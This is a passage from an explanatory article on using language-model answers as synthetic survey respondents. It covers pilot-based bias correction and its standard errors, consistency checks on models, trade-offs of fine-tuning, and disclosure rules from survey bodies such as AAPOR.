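According to Hullman and colleagues, the correction assumes that the real and simulated people come from the same population, or that the researcher can weight them to match it, and that the model did not train on the pilot's answers. A pilot of volunteers recruited online can correct the estimate for people like those volunteers, who may differ from the rest of the town. Even when the assumptions hold, the correction is right only on average, so the estimate from a single pilot can be off by chance.

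### When the correction makes things worse

The correction removes the lean but can add noise. If the simulated group is very large, the standard error, or typical chance error, of the corrected estimate is about

√[(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁*s*₂) / *n*],

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the people's and the model's answers, *r* is the correlation between them, and *n* is the number of people in the pilot. Here *s*₁ is 49.8 points, *s*₂ is 48.3 points and *n* is 200.

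If the correlation is 0.38, the standard error is 3.9 points, which is worse than the 3.5 points from using the 200 human answers alone. If it is 0.70, the standard error falls to 2.7 points. The full correction improves on the human answers alone only if the correlation is above about 0.48.

Weighting the correction avoids this loss:

estimate = 54 − λ × (63 − 62)

With λ = 0, the researcher ignores the model and reports 54%. With λ = 1, the researcher applies the full correction and reports 53%. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) points out that the permitted values of λ include 0 and 1, so the best value can do no worse than either. With a very large simulated group, the best value is *r* × *s*₁/*s*₂.

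| | Correlation 0.38 | Correlation 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, 200 people alone | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Standard error, full correction | 3.9 points | 2.7 points |
| Best weight (λ) | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Standard error, weighted correction | 3.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Weighted estimate | 53.6% | 53.3% |

The researcher has to estimate the best weight from the pilot, so in a very small pilot the weighted version could do slightly worse than the human answers alone.

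### How much the correction is worth

The gain is easiest to judge as an effective sample size, the number of people who would give an equally precise estimate without a model. For the weighted correction, it is about *n*/(1 − *r*²). With the 200 people in the pilot, the effective sample size is about 234 if the correlation is 0.38 and about 392 if it is 0.70.

Published gains have been close to the lower figure. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska et al. (2025) combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predictions from a model. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human answers from each of two large social surveys and gained up to 14%. For a simple average, gains of this size correspond to a correlation of about 0.35.

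Better models may raise that correlation, but only up to a limit, because people's answers to the same question change from one occasion to the next. A 14% gain on a pilot of 200 is equivalent to 28 extra interviews. Rothschild and colleagues note that online panels are still fairly cheap, so many researchers would do better to pay for the interviews. The correction makes more sense when each respondent is expensive, as in a trial of a health programme.

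No minimum pilot size works for every study, according to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026). The size needed depends on factors such as how much people's answers vary, how many people respond, and which subgroup the researcher wants to describe. If only 30 of the 200 residents are under 25, the standard error for that group's human answers is about 9 points.

Some questions also need more human answers than others. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses earlier surveys that both people and models answered to predict which new questions a model will handle badly. Researchers can then ask more people those questions. Suppose a researcher can collect 400 human answers across two questions. The correlation between human and model answers is 0.38 on the first and 0.70 on the second, and people's answers vary by a similar amount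 on both. The total squared error is smallest when the first question gets about 226 answers and the second about 174.

### Checks to run before paying for a pilot

Some models give answers so inconsistent that a pilot would waste money. Neumann and colleagues propose two checks that need few human answers or none. The version of their study published at the 2026 AAAI conference repeats the harm-rating task and adds GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini to the original seven models, and none of the nine passed every check.

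Logical consistency requires a model's ratings for people in general to fall between its ratings when it answers as men and as women. The weak test requires this for a chosen share of the claims about a topic. The strong test requires a single mix of men and women, such as half and half, to reproduce the general ratings for every claim on that topic.

The published results cover 96 combinations of six models, four divisive topics and four prompts. Twelve passed the weak test when the required share was 80% of claims, and two passed when it was 90%. Nineteen passed the strong test. A model passes either test unless its answers clearly contradict the requirement, but failing the strong test takes more evidence, which may be why more combinations passed it.

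**Agreement with expectations.** The researcher picks obvious claims on which men and women should agree, such as that a circle is round, and topics on which they should differ, such as abortion. The GPT-3.5 releases failed on the obvious claims, and GPT-4 failed on abortion. GPT-4.1 came closest to passing. Its answers for men and women differed by 0.43 points on abortion, but also by 0.12 points on the obvious claims. A researcher who had decided in advance how small a difference to ignore might have accepted 0.12 points on a six-point scale.

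A researcher who has some human answers can also compare the size of the gaps between groups in the human and AI answers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini understated the difference between real men and women on all four divisive topics, as the older GPT-4 and Llama 3 had.

An earlier version of the study included a third check, on whether answers stay stable when a provider updates a model. Neumann and colleagues cited work by Chen et al. in which 27% of the multiple-choice answers in OpinionQA differed between two releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A correction calculated for one release may therefore be wrong for the next.

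### Can matching one group worsen the fit elsewhere?

Forcing a model's answers to match those of men and women, or of each party's supporters, may make the answers less accurate in other ways. Neumann and colleagues found some support for this objection when they compared remedies. They fine-tuned the January 2024 release of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the average ratings that men, women and everyone together gave to 40 claims, then tested it on 120 others. They also tried putting examples of human ratings in the prompt, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the claim being rated.

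The table converts their percentages into the number of tests passed.

| Method | Weak consistency (of 16) | Strong consistency (of 4) | Expected gaps (of 2) | Human gaps (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt, first wording | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Persona prompt, second wording | 7 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Random examples | 9 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Similar examples | 14 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

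Fine-tuning corrected the gaps between men and women on every topic, but the model's ratings for people in general then fell between the men's and women's ratings less often. The evidence is limited to one old model, and the 16 weak tests come from applying four thresholds to only four topics. Still, fine-tuning can make a model match the difference between two groups but answer less coherently about the population they make up.

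The same thing can happen when a researcher adjusts the answers directly. Suppose the town has equal numbers of younger and older women and men, and the researcher lowers every woman's support for the pool by 10 points to make the average for women correct.

| | Real support | Model | After matching women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Older women | 40% | 60% | 50% |
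| Younger men | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Older men | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All women | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| All younger residents | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| All older residents | 45% | 55% | 50% |

The adjustment corrects the figure for women and halves the error for older residents. But the model's figure for younger residents had been exactly right, and the adjustment makes it 5 points too low. Matching each party's average could likewise make the figures for its rural and urban supporters less accurate.

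The objection applies if the researcher subtracts the same 9 points from every group, but not if they use the pilot to correct only the town's overall average, because that correction makes no claim about groups. To correct groups separately, researchers can use the pilot to estimate how the model's error varies with age, sex and other traits, then subtract the predicted error from each simulated answer. Hullman and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Ludwig et al. (2025).

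Correcting each group separately requires more people, because dividing a pilot of 200 equally among the four groups in the table leaves only 50 in each, with a standard error of up to 7 points for each group's human answers. A researcher should choose the traits before seeing the results and check the corrected answers on at least one trait not used in the correction.

### What survey bodies ask for

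Professional guidance on synthetic respondents is recent and mostly covers what researchers should disclose. In May 2026, Rothschild and colleagues judged synthetic responses to be the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, especially when the responses replace people entirely. They prefer the term "synthetic responses" to "synthetic samples" because nobody has drawn a sample. They recommend including at least some human respondents and warn against using only language models to evaluate other models' work.

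In June 2026, AAPOR's members wrote several of these ideas into their rules. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), AI-generated cases are not research participants, and researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or a "survey". Researchers who mix human and AI answers must make clear that not all the answers came from humans. They must also disclose the number of human responses, the tasks AI performed, and how people checked its output. AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), a list for its Transparency Initiative, requires researchers to describe how they generated any synthetic responses.

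These rules make a study easier to judge but don't guarantee that its results are accurate. The code sets no maximum error and allows researchers to state that information about validation is unknown or unavailable. *Code in Action*, the Insights Association's guidance for market researchers, goes a little further and says researchers should not present synthetic data as equivalent to human answers without appropriate validation.

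For journals, Rothschild and colleagues propose a longer list of disclosures, including the model's version, settings and prompts, and urge editors to require these disclosures for publication. In *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research* (*Nature*, 2026), Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues treat the replacement of human respondents as a real risk but argue for a measured response, because survey research has adapted to new technology before. Several of these researchers served on the AAPOR task force, so the article and the task force's report are not independent judgements.

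### What a study should report

A study that uses AI answers in place of people's, or alongside them, should report enough for readers to see how far the lean could have affected its results:

- **People:** how many took part, how the researchers recruited them, when they answered, and how many belonged to each group the study describes. The number of AI answers should never appear as the sample size.
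- **Model:** the exact version, dates of use, settings, full prompts and any fine-tuning, including which human answers the researchers used for it.
- **Method of asking:** whether the model gave single answers, probabilities or whole distributions, how often it refused, and how much the results changed with the wording and order of the questions.
- **Estimates:** the model's uncorrected figure, the figure from people alone and the corrected figure, each with its standard error where one applies. For the swimming pool, with a correlation of 0.38, these would be 62%, 54% (3.5 points) and 53.6% (3.3 points). The standard error of the uncorrected figure would be misleading because it ignores the lean.
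- **Correction:** the correlation between human and AI answers, the weight, and the reasons for believing that the pilot represents the same population as the simulated people.
- **Groups:** the model's error for each group before and after correction, including groups that the researchers did not use to make the correction.
- **Failed checks:** every quality check the researchers ran, with the results for all the models and prompts they tried, including those they abandoned.
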